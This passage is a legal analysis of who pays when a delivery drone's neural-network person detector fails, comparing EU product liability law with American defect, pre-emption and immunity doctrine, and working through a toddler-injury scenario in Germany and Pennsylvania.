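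This reply is convincing for large operators but much less so for small ones. Leloudas and Bulut point out that contracts often limit what a commercial buyer can recover. The surveying company may also be unable to afford the experts needed to prove that the network was defective. These problems hardly affect Amazon, which designs the drones it flies.

Whether an operator can recover its losses from the supplier also affects whether anyone fixes a faulty detector. Suppose 50 operators use the same detector, and one of its faults costs each of them $6,000 a year. The supplier could fix it for $100,000. The fault costs the operators $300,000 a year in total, so the fix is worthwhile, but no single operator would pay for it. The supplier has little reason to pay either, unless the operators can pass their losses back or switch to another detector.

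An insurer that covers all 50 operators would see the whole $300,000 and could charge more for drones that use the faulty detector, which would push buyers towards a better one. To do that, it would need to know which detector and version each drone was running when it crashed. People told the Law Commission that access to incident data would be critical for insurers, but operators often don't have to report a drone accident unless it injures someone.

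## The case for making the manufacturer pay

Supporters of producer liability want the manufacturer and its suppliers to pay when a drone's detector fails, because only they can correct it. A surveying company can clean the lens before take-off and keep its drone on the ground in fog, but it can't add images of wheelchair users to the detector's training data, retrain the network or send a corrected version to everyone else who owns the same drone. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", and thought the law should generally make that party bear the loss.

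The case for manufacturer liability is strongest for a fault that many drones share, because a manufacturer that owes the whole cost of the fault has a reason to fix it, while no single operator does. It is weaker when the accident depends on how someone used the drone. For example, an operator can check a landing site far more cheaply than a manufacturer can build a detector that works at every site.

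Product liability law lets victims claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness. But unlike strict operator liability, it requires them to show that the product was defective, which is difficult with a neural network.

### Who has to pay under EU law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The directive settles the question by explicitly listing software as a product.

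Suppose a manufacturer buys a person detector from a specialist firm and builds it into a delivery drone, and the drone lands on a toddler. If the detector made the drone defective, the parents can claim full compensation from either company, and the two companies can divide the cost between them later. If the specialist is outside the EU, the parents can also claim from the company that imported the detector. A company that builds drones for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the directive would cover Amazon even if it never sold its drones.

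The specialist can escape if it proves that the fault lay in the drone's design or in the manufacturer's instructions. For example, it might have trained the network on sharp images, only for the manufacturer to fit a cheaper, blurrier lens. Two other rules shift costs towards the drone manufacturer:

- A small software firm can get the manufacturer to agree in advance not to recover the compensation from it. The parents can still sue the small firm directly.
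- Developers who release free and open-source software outside any business are exempt. A manufacturer that builds their detector into a drone is liable for its defects.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) states in its preamble that information is not a product, so a firm that only sold the training images is probably outside the directive. The developer who trained on bad images would then be responsible for them.

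The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), private property and private data, but not property used only for work. The owner of a construction crane hit by a drone in Europe would need another legal basis for a claim, while a family whose garage roof was damaged could use the directive. National law can't cap compensation under the directive. In Germany, by contrast, a family can recover only about a million dollars from the drone's keeper without proving fault.

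An operator or insurer that has paid the family can take over the family's claim against the manufacturer if national law or a contract provides for it. This might help a small operator whose purchase contract limits what it can recover, since no contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the victim. The claim wouldn't cover the operator's own wrecked drone.

### How a court decides whether a drone is defective

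A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a manufacturer can't set the standard by writing an undemanding specification. A warning in the manual that the drone detects small children poorly would not make an otherwise defective drone safe either.

When deciding whether a product is defective, courts have to consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, safety rules and any recall. If the product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider its failure to do so. The European Union gives the example of a smoke alarm, but a detect-and-avoid system fits the description just as well. The preamble adds that a court should be able to treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already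 proven defective. This applies particularly well to neural networks, since every drone with the same software version has identical weights.

The directive also changes the date at which courts judge safety. Wagner, in a statement to the German parliament, lists a more dynamic notion of defect among its main innovations. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the fault probably arose after the sale. That defence no longer works if the fault came from software under the manufacturer's control, and a drone stays under its control for as long as the manufacturer can send updates. If a retrained network starts failing to detect paragliders in 2029, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the 2027 version detected them.

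A manufacturer can also be liable for withholding an update that the drone needed to stay safe. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that knows its detector misses cables and leaves the old version in service may be liable for the resulting harm. If the operator refuses to install the fix, the manufacturer has a good defence. A better detector in next year's drone does not by itself make this year's drone defective.

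An update can legally turn an old drone into a new product if it changes the drone's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also increases or alters the danger. Aviation or product safety rules may set a different threshold. A drone sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new directive after major retraining, although courts will have to decide how much retraining is enough.

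### Proving a defect inside a neural network

The toddler's parents don't have the drone's images or the manufacturer's test results. Once they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. The manufacturer may also have to compile new material and present it in a form the parents can understand. For example, the parents might ask for the detector's miss rates by age and posture, which the manufacturer may never have calculated.

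Courts must presume that the drone was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The drone breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes lacking a recorder that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
- Despite the disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the parents show that a defect is likely.

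The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. A drone that switches off its propellers 66 metres up has obviously malfunctioned. The malfunction is less obvious when a drone lands smoothly on a child, because its only failure was not detecting the child, so the parents would probably need the last presumption. The preamble shows that lawmakers had such cases in mind, since it names machine learning as a source of complexity and says claimants need not explain how an AI system works.

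The disclosure rule applies only to the defendant. If the parents sue the manufacturer but the operator holds the flight recordings, whether the parents can get them depends on national procedure, so it may be wise to sue both. The presumptions also help only with proving facts. Even if everyone agrees that the network missed the child and that it misses one person in 10,000, the parents still need the court to accept that such a miss is a defect.

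### The defence that nobody could have known

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that, while it controlled the drone, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, regardless of what the company knew.

The parents have the better argument if a simple test would have exposed the fault, even if nobody had thought of running it. Suppose a network overlooks people in reflective silver raincoats. Anyone could have bought such a raincoat, photographed someone wearing it and tested the network on the picture. The manufacturer could argue that no known method would have revealed every gap in its training data, and EASA's own research project supports that claim, but finding this gap didn't require such a method.

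German case law supports the same conclusion. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice refused this defence to the producer of a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. The industry knew that such cracks occurred, even though inspectors could not find every one. Drone manufacturers likewise know that their detectors miss some people, though they can't predict which ones.

Countries can abolish the defence, so the answer may depend on which country the drone lands in. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will still not allow it, while Germany keeps it for nearly all products.

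### Which countries have changed their laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished, twelve that had draft laws and twelve that had published no draft. Some have made progress since.

| Country | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Parliament adopted the law on 16 December 2025 |
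| Lithuania | Parliament adopted the law on 25 June 2026 |
| Croatia | Amended its existing law on 7 July 2026 |
| Germany | Parliament passed the law on 8 October 2026; published on 27 October |
| Sweden | Committee backed the bill on 19 November; proposed start date 1 January 2027 |
| Austria | Consultation on a draft ended on 12 November; no government bill by 4 December |
| Netherlands, Slovakia | Bills before parliament in late summer |
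| France | Working group and consultations, but no published draft in late summer |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known public progress in late summer |

The German and Austrian entries come from Januschewsky, and the Swedish one from Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

The delays matter because a private person generally can't enforce an EU directive against a company. A Spanish victim in early 2027 may have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. The rules also differ among countries that meet the deadline. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive" for the difficulty a claimant must face, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there and may conflict with the directive.

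The United Kingdom is not bound by any of this. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 implements the old European rules, and it is still doubtful whether software sold on its own counts as a product under that Act.

### American defect law

American product liability is mostly state law, but courts in nearly every state recognise the same three types of defect.

| Defect | What went wrong | Example for a person detector |
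|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | This drone differs from the intended design | The factory installed an obsolete set of weights |
| Design | The whole model is unreasonably dangerous | The drone relies on one camera to find people at dusk |
| Warning | The manufacturer gave inadequate instructions or warnings | The manual doesn't mention that detection is poor at dusk |

A manufacturing defect is the easiest kind to prove, because the court compares the product with its intended design and the manufacturer's care is irrelevant. But most failures of a trained network will be design defects, because a network that fails to detect a person is usually the one the manufacturer meant to install.

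Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors don't need to understand the mathematics of a perception system to decide that a delivery drone shouldn't land on a child. In 1994, however, California's Supreme Court limited this test to cases in which everyday experience is enough to judge the product. A manufacturer would argue that the test therefore doesn't apply to neural networks, because nobody has everyday experience of them.

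The risk-utility test compares the danger of the design with the cost of reducing it. Suppose a drone makes 10,000 deliveries in its lifetime and finds a person on the landing spot in one of every 100. If the detector misses one person in 10,000, and one miss in ten causes an injury costing $1 million, the expected loss over the drone's life is:

10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

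A thermal camera that halved the detector's misses would save $500. If the camera cost $400, a jury could find a design without it defective. If the detector missed only one person in 100,000, the camera would save $50, so the manufacturer could reasonably leave it out.

In many states, a victim who blames the design of a network has to propose a specific safer design that was feasible when the manufacturer sold the product. Texas requires this by statute in most design-defect cases.

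The obvious proposal is a retrained network. With hindsight, the victim's expert can almost always train a network on the accident images until it detects the child, but that doesn't show which people it would now miss. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that retraining can also make a detector worse in unrelated conditions. A convincing expert would use data and methods available at the time of sale, then compare the original and retrained networks on images that neither side had used for training.

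Victims will often have a stronger case if they propose a change outside the network, such as a second sensor, a lower score threshold or a ban on landings at dusk. The strongest alternative is one the manufacturer has already sold. Anyone hurt when Amazon's MK30 drones shut off their propellers in the air, for example, could have pointed to the metal prongs on the previous model.

A supplier of a perception model is generally liable if the model is defective. Even if the model is sound, the supplier may be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the model into a drone and the integration made the drone dangerous. American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat standalone software as a product, though a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot company in 2025. This hesitation could protect a supplier that delivers only a file of weights,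 but it does little for the drone's manufacturer, because a drone is a product.

### What a jury made of Tesla's Autopilot

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the leading American jury case on this kind of technology. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. McGee bent down to pick up a phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

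In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a pedestrian's death in a Model S crash. Tesla was ordered to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the website Electrek. Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, roughly $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial judge had failed to apply Florida's legal cap.

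The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to check that they were watching the road, and encouraged them to trust it too much. These complaints concern warnings and the design around the network, so the lawyers did not have to show that a better network would have recognised the Chevrolet. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator.

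The complaint about unsuitable roads also applies well to drones. If a manufacturer knows its detector works only in daylight and could program the drone not to take off at night, it will have trouble explaining why it left that choice to the customer. Like Benavides and Angulo, people under a flight path never agreed to take part.

Other parts of the case apply less well to drones. The jury assigned most of the blame to a distracted driver, who has no equivalent in an autonomous delivery flight. More of the blame might then fall on the manufacturer, or the operator might be blamed as the driver was. A toddler's parents also can't say that advertising misled them into trusting the drone, though a surveying company that bought it could. The verdict doesn't bind other courts. An appeals ruling on design defects would influence them more than the jury's figures, but the judges could decide the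 case on the size of the punitive damages alone.

### Bills that would change the rules

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. That would remove most of the doubt about suing the supplier of a perception model. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead shield developers when professionals such as doctors use their systems with clients, provided the developers publish certain documentation. That protection would rarely apply when a drone hits a stranger. Both bills will lapse if Congress has not passed them by early January 2027, when its current term ends.

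Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain cases. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, but 凤凰网 reports that its sponsor can file it again.

European lawmakers are divided over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI, after the Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament who rejects innovation as an argument against such rules: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

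### Is one miss in 10,000 a defect?

A drone's landing-site detector misses one person in 10,000, as its specification allows, and one of the people it misses is a toddler. The manufacturer tested the network honestly, and the drone is identical to every other drone of its model. Neither the European directive nor American case law makes clear whether the parents have a claim.

Those who want the manufacturer to pay can argue that a missed detection is itself a defect. A bottler pays for the one bottle in a million that explodes, however good its factory is. The directive's rule on products meant to prevent damage supports this argument. On the figures used above, the manufacturer would owe an average of $1,000 per drone, or ten cents per delivery. The manufacturer would then fit the $400 thermal camera without a court order, because the camera would save it $500.

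The manufacturer can answer that this drone, unlike the exploding bottle, was no different from the others. The same network found the other 9,999 people, so if one miss makes it defective, then every copy is defective, and so is every detector anyone can build. On this view the court should ask whether the miss rate was too high, given what other designs achieve and what they cost. The European Court of Justice took a related approach to pacemakers in the 2015 *Boston Scientific* case. As Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains, the court held that devices from a group with a significantly higher than normal failure rate could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. That would help the victim of a drone that misses one person in 1,000 when rival models miss one in 10,000, but not the victim of a drone that misses one in 10,000 if no one can build a better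 one.

If courts accept the manufacturer's answer, the parents get nothing from the manufacturer. Companies will also compete to influence what counts as a normal miss rate, and courts will have no rival products to compare with the first detector of its kind.

A better approach is to find out whom the detector misses. Suppose one in 2,000 people on the landing spots uses a wheelchair, and the detector misses one in five wheelchair users but nobody else. Its overall miss rate is then one in 10,000 (1/2,000 × 1/5). A random test with 10,000 people would include about five wheelchair users and one miss, which would look like bad luck. Although the average meets the specification, few people would accept that a drone is safe if it fails to see one in five wheelchair users, and the public is surely entitled to expect more.

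This approach fails if the group is defined too narrowly. The parents' expert could replay the accident images and show that the frozen network misses this toddler, on this blanket, in this light, every time. Any miss described that narrowly has a 100% failure rate, so the parents would again be arguing that every miss is a defect. Courts would need to ask whether a competent developer should have tested the group separately. That is clearly true of wheelchair users, small children and people lying down, but not of people under grey blankets at 4 p.m. in October.

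Courts should therefore find a defect if either the misses form a concentrated pattern or the system's average performance is worse than that of affordable alternatives. The remaining misses are scattered ones that no reasonable design would have prevented. Making manufacturers pay for those would give them little to fix, though it would spread the cost over everyone who buys a drone. Where the operator is strictly liable, as in Britain, the toddler's family is compensated even if the manufacturer is not liable. In most American states, or after an accident with a pavement robot, the family may get nothing from anyone, so the case for treating every miss as a defect is much stronger there.

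## What an approval or a standard is worth in court

A manufacturer sued because its drone failed to detect a toddler will probably argue that a regulator approved the drone or that it met every accepted standard. In most places, either argument helps the defence but does not end the claim.

Manufacturers think approval should count for more. An engineer can design a detector to meet one published threshold, but can't design it to satisfy whatever juries in fifty states may later think reasonable. A jury also sees only one accident. If it decides that the drone should have aborted its landing on weaker evidence that a person was there, the manufacturer will lower the detector's score threshold. Other drones will then abort more landings and fly home over other people with less battery left. A regulator can weigh both risks in advance, and it may have examined the design closely. The Third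 Circuit's *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corp.* (2016), the leading American decision on this question, gives the example of an airliner certification application with 300,000 drawings and 1,600 hours of flight tests.

Opponents reply that approval is only a minimum. The authority checks a sample of the work, relies mostly on the manufacturer's data, and decides before the product has been in service for long. These limits matter more for a neural network than for an engine. EASA's research found no reliable way to show that a set of training images is complete, so an authority that approves a detector can't have verified that its training images were complete. Approval therefore deserves much more weight on the points the authority examined than on everything else.

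### Europe: breaking a rule counts for more than obeying it

Under the European Union's new product liability directive, a court presumes that a drone is defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm. Meeting every rule does not create a presumption that the drone is safe.

Compliance with the law is a complete defence only if it caused the defect. Suppose the law required a particular flashing light, and its glare blinded the drone's landing camera. The manufacturer could escape liability because it had no legal way to build the drone differently. A standard that allows a weak detector doesn't provide this defence, since the manufacturer was free to fit a better one.

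In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), an English judge treated regulatory approval as evidence that could carry considerable weight, but not as an automatic defence. The case concerned a broken hip implant and was decided under the older European rules that Britain still applies.

### American pre-emption

In the United States, a manufacturer can also argue pre-emption, meaning that federal law displaces the state law behind the claim. Field pre-emption applies when Congress has left the states no room to regulate any part of a subject. Conflict pre-emption applies when a company can't obey both its federal and state duties, or when the state duty obstructs a federal purpose.

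David Sikkelee died in July 2005 when the Cessna he was flying crashed just after take-off in North Carolina. His widow, Jill, argued that vibration had loosened screws in the engine's carburettor and let fuel leak. The engine's manufacturer, Lycoming, held an FAA type certificate for the design, and the trial judge ruled that the certificate was enough to show Lycoming had met the required standard of care. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reversed that ruling. It treated the certificate as a baseline, because Congress had told the FAA to set only "minimum standards", and held that claims about aircraft design could go ahead under state law.

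The court left room for conflict pre-emption, however. The FAA had argued that courts should reject a claim that challenges a feature the agency expressly approved, because the manufacturer has to build what the certificate describes. It argued that a claim should proceed if the agency left the feature to the manufacturer. Under that approach, if a detector's approved design fixes the score threshold at 0.5 and the manufacturer can't change it without permission, federal law might block a claim that the threshold should have been 0.4. It would not block a claim in the same lawsuit that the training images included too few toddlers if the FAA had never ruled on the images.

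A manufacturer might therefore want the FAA to fix as much of the design as possible, but it can't freely update any feature the FAA fixes. The pre-emption argument also became weaker when the Sikkelee case returned to the Third Circuit. Jones Day (2018), a law firm, reports that the judges rejected conflict pre-emption on the facts by two votes to one. The Third Circuit (2018) reasoned that Lycoming could have changed its design and that nothing showed the FAA would have refused. A drone company that releases a new neural network every month will have trouble arguing that it wasn't free to improve the old one.

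Operators face a different rule in these three states. In *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), the same court held that federal standards govern how people operate aircraft in flight, while state law still provides the compensation. One of those standards forbids "careless or reckless" operation. Federal regulations count authorising an aircraft's use as operating it, so a company that dispatches a drone can break this standard even if nobody steers the drone.

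If a claim survives pre-emption, state law decides how much an approval counts. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the mandatory federal safety standards for the risk in question, although the victim can rebut this. Pennsylvania takes nearly the opposite approach in strict liability claims. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a case about a scaffold, its Supreme Court upheld a ruling that kept evidence of compliance with government and industry standards from the jury, though the judges didn't agree on a single opinion. A manufacturer facing such a claim there might therefore be unable to tell the jury that its detector was approved.

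### The 18-year limit and the regulator's immunity

The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* generally bars lawsuits against the manufacturer of a small aircraft over an accident that happens more than 18 years after the aircraft's first delivery. The Act covers only aircraft that have an FAA type certificate or airworthiness certificate, have fewer than 20 passenger seats and aren't in scheduled passenger service. A certified delivery drone with no seats seems to qualify, but an uncertified one doesn't.

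The limit would rarely matter for drones, because it doesn't apply to the death or injury of anyone who was not aboard the aircraft, and nobody is aboard a delivery drone. That exception doesn't mention property, so the owner of a garage hit by a 19-year-old certified drone might have no claim against its manufacturer. However, the time limit restarts for a new part that caused the accident, and courts would have to decide whether a retrained network counts as a new part. The limit also doesn't protect a manufacturer that knowingly misled the FAA about the fault.

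Europe's time limit is shorter and covers injuries on the ground. A victim usually has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but generally loses the claim ten years after the product went on the market.

Victims will rarely be able to sue the FAA for approving a bad detector. In 1973 a fire in a Boeing 707's lavatory killed 124 of the 135 people on board. Families argued that the FAA's predecessor should not have certified the aircraft, because its towel bin couldn't contain a fire. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claims, along with those from another crash. Federal law bars lawsuits over official decisions that involve policy judgement, and the court held that this covers both the FAA's choice to rely on spot checks and the way its staff carry them out. The agency had fewer than 400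 engineers for certification, so it delegated some of the work, typically to manufacturers' own employees. In 2012 a federal appeals court applied the same immunity in *Holbrook v. United States*, where an FAA inspector had certified an individual aircraft.

The immunity has limits. In 1988 the Supreme Court allowed a family to sue the government for allegedly licensing a polio vaccine without receiving the test data its own rules required. The government might also be open to suit if an FAA official skipped a mandatory step, but it would not be if the official merely judged the evidence badly.

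The FAA's immunity is a good reason not to give manufacturers immunity too. The Supreme Court put the duty to meet safety rules on manufacturers and operators because the FAA could check only part of their work. If FAA approval also protected the manufacturer, a victim might have no claim against either the company that designed the detector or the agency that approved it.

### When the manufacturer declares its own compliance

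According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones flown under the proposed Part 108 would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate, so there would often be no certificate for either side to cite in court. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* describes the system as "self-declarative compliance". A manufacturer could show that the FAA had accepted the standard, but usually not that the agency had examined the manufacturer's training data, miss rates or landing software.

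That would remove most of the case for conflict pre-emption, but not all of it. Carmakers also certify their own compliance, yet in 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the regulator had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints. In 2011 the court allowed a similar claim about seat belts because preserving the manufacturer's choice was not an important federal objective in that case. If the final Part 108 presents a free choice between cameras and radar as a safety policy in its own right, a manufacturer could try the airbag argument, but it would probably fail if the rule simply doesn't specify a sensor.

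A declaration can also hurt the company that signs it. If it claims that the drone detects people but the supporting tests covered only adults in daylight, the family's lawyer can point out the gap in court.

A court in Europe has good reason to give more weight to EASA's verification of a design at SORA level IV than to a designer's own declaration at level III, at least on the points EASA checked.

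### How each side can use the records

The documents that a company prepares for a regulator can later become evidence against it. The operational design domain, which states the conditions a system is designed to operate in, matters most in dividing blame. The manufacturer can blame the operator for an accident outside those conditions, while the operator can blame the manufacturer for one within them. This tempts manufacturers to state narrow limits, but European courts also consider foreseeable use, such as deliveries at dusk in December.

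Test results close to a limit are useful to both sides. A manufacturer that never tested its detector just below the minimum light can't show that it considered what would happen there. If it did test, and found that the miss rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50, it knew that the detector was far less reliable below the limit. The family would then ask why the drone didn't enforce the limit.

Monitor logs can help or hurt a defendant in the same way. If a drone records that it is too dark and lands anyway, the log supports a claim against both the operator and the manufacturer. A log of 600 earlier landings below the light limit would be worse for them, especially if the manufacturer received the data and did nothing.

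Lawyers may therefore advise companies to write less down. This is risky in Europe, where courts may presume a product defective if the company fails to disclose evidence. In DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chambers of commerce urged lawmakers to preserve procedural fairness in the disclosure rules. The directive already protects trade secrets. In American federal courts, victims can't use a repair made after the accident to prove negligence or a defect, so the manufacturer has one less reason to delay retraining the detector.

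Part 108 would require some useful records. Operators would record the time, path and landing location of each flight, and manufacturers would keep test data and track design changes. Operators would also report unplanned landings and any damage above $500. The FAA does not list camera images or network outputs among the required records, so a family might not be able to learn from them why the drone landed where it did.

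### Contracts and insurance

Contracts largely decide which company ends up paying, even where they can't reduce what the victim is owed. A manufacturer might require the delivery company to cover any claim from a flight outside the light limits. The detector's supplier might cap its liability at the $200,000 licence fee. If a fault in the detector cost the manufacturer $1.2 million, the manufacturer could recover at most a sixth of that from the supplier. Businesses can usually agree to such caps, although German courts often strike down broad ones in standard terms.

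Each company's insurer normally pays on the company's behalf and then takes over its claims against the other companies, so the later stages of a dispute are mostly between insurers. Gaps in cover are common. Aviation policies may exclude flights that break the terms of the operator's permission. General business policies often exclude products used in aircraft, so a firm that sells the same detector for warehouse robots and drones may be insured only for the robots. Where insurance is compulsory, German law generally requires the insurer to pay the victim up to the legal minimum cover, even if the customer broke the policy's conditions. The insurer can then reclaim the money from the customer.

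The German insurers' association GDV expects the new product liability law to bring more, longer and more complex lawsuits, partly because it contains so many undefined terms. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, drew attention in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers. Insurers have an interest in predicting high costs, but the prediction is plausible for neural networks because courts have no settled miss rate to apply.

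### A toddler in a garden at dusk

A delivery company buys a drone whose manual forbids landing when the light on the ground is below 50 lux, about the level in a dim living room. One December afternoon the drone takes off at 80 lux. When it reaches the customer's garden five minutes later, its sensor reads 40 lux. The software warns an employee who is watching several other drones, but the software doesn't stop the landing. The detector, which the manufacturer bought from a specialist firm, misses a toddler. The drone lands on the child and causes a permanent injury, with losses of $3 million.

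**In Germany**, the child's health insurer pays for treatment first and takes over that part of the claim. The delivery company, as the drone's keeper, owes the family up to about $1 million, which its liability insurer pays. The family has to prove only that the drone caused the injury, not that the company was at fault.

For the other $2 million, the family must prove either that the company was careless or that the drone was defective. The light reading is strong evidence of carelessness. The company can argue that there was enough light at take-off, but light fades quickly at dusk and a careful operator plans for the whole flight.

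The law that governs the claim against the manufacturer depends on when this particular drone went on the market. According to BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by a German medical technology association, the old law still applies to products sold up to and including 8 December 2026. A drone from the same production line sold the next day comes under the new law, with its rules on disclosure and presumptions.

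Under the new law, the family can argue that the drone was defective because it landed despite measuring too little light. The family doesn't need to prove that the detector should have worked in the dark. The manufacturer will point to the manual and perhaps to EASA's verification. Neither is a complete defence, because no rule prevented the manufacturer from programming the drone to turn back. The operator's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the family. The parents' failure to keep the child indoors probably doesn't reduce it either, since the directive allows a reduction only for the fault of the victim or of someone for whom the victim is responsible.

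If both companies are liable, the family can collect the full $3 million from either. If the court then assigns 60% of the responsibility to the delivery company and 40% to the manufacturer, a manufacturer that had paid the full amount could reclaim $1.8 million from the delivery company. The manufacturer would probably recover nothing from the specialist, whose detector was only meant to work above 50 lux. If the sensor had read 55 lux, the specialist would face a much greater risk of liability, though the parties would still have to argue about whether a single missed detection is a defect.

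**In Pennsylvania**, health insurance again pays for treatment first, and the insurer can often recover some of that money from any settlement. Nobody automatically owes the family the first $1 million. To make the delivery company pay, the family has to show that the company operated the drone carelessly, as judged by the federal standard. Landing in less light than the stated minimum is good evidence of carelessness.

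The family can use either the risk-utility test or the consumer-expectations test against the manufacturer. The drone already had a light sensor, so the safer design is a short piece of code that cancels the landing. In the strict liability claim, the manufacturer might not be allowed to tell the jury that the drone met the standards. It could argue pre-emption if the FAA had expressly approved the landing software, but not easily if the manufacturer had only declared its own compliance. The 18-year limit doesn't apply because the child was not aboard. The FAA is almost certainly immune.

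Pennsylvania also divides the payment differently. Under its Fair Share Act, a defendant generally pays only its own share unless it bears at least 60% of the responsibility. Courts disagree about whether this rule applies when the victim did nothing wrong, as in this case, since a toddler can't legally be negligent. The disagreement matters if the delivery company goes bankrupt. The table assumes that the manufacturer can always pay and that, when both companies are liable, responsibility is divided 60–40 in the same way in both places.

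| What happened | Family receives in Germany | Family receives in Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 40 lux; both companies liable and able to pay | $3 million | $3 million |
| 40 lux; both liable, but the delivery company can pay only $1 million | $3 million | $2.2 million, or $3 million if the Fair Share Act doesn't apply |
| 55 lux; no carelessness, but the drone was defective | $3 million | $3 million |
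| 55 lux; no carelessness and no defect | About $1 million | Nothing |

Much of this depends on the light reading, which is not among the records the FAA has said operators would have to keep under Part 108. An expert could estimate the light from the time of landing and the weather, but a passing cloud can easily lower it from 55 lux to 40.
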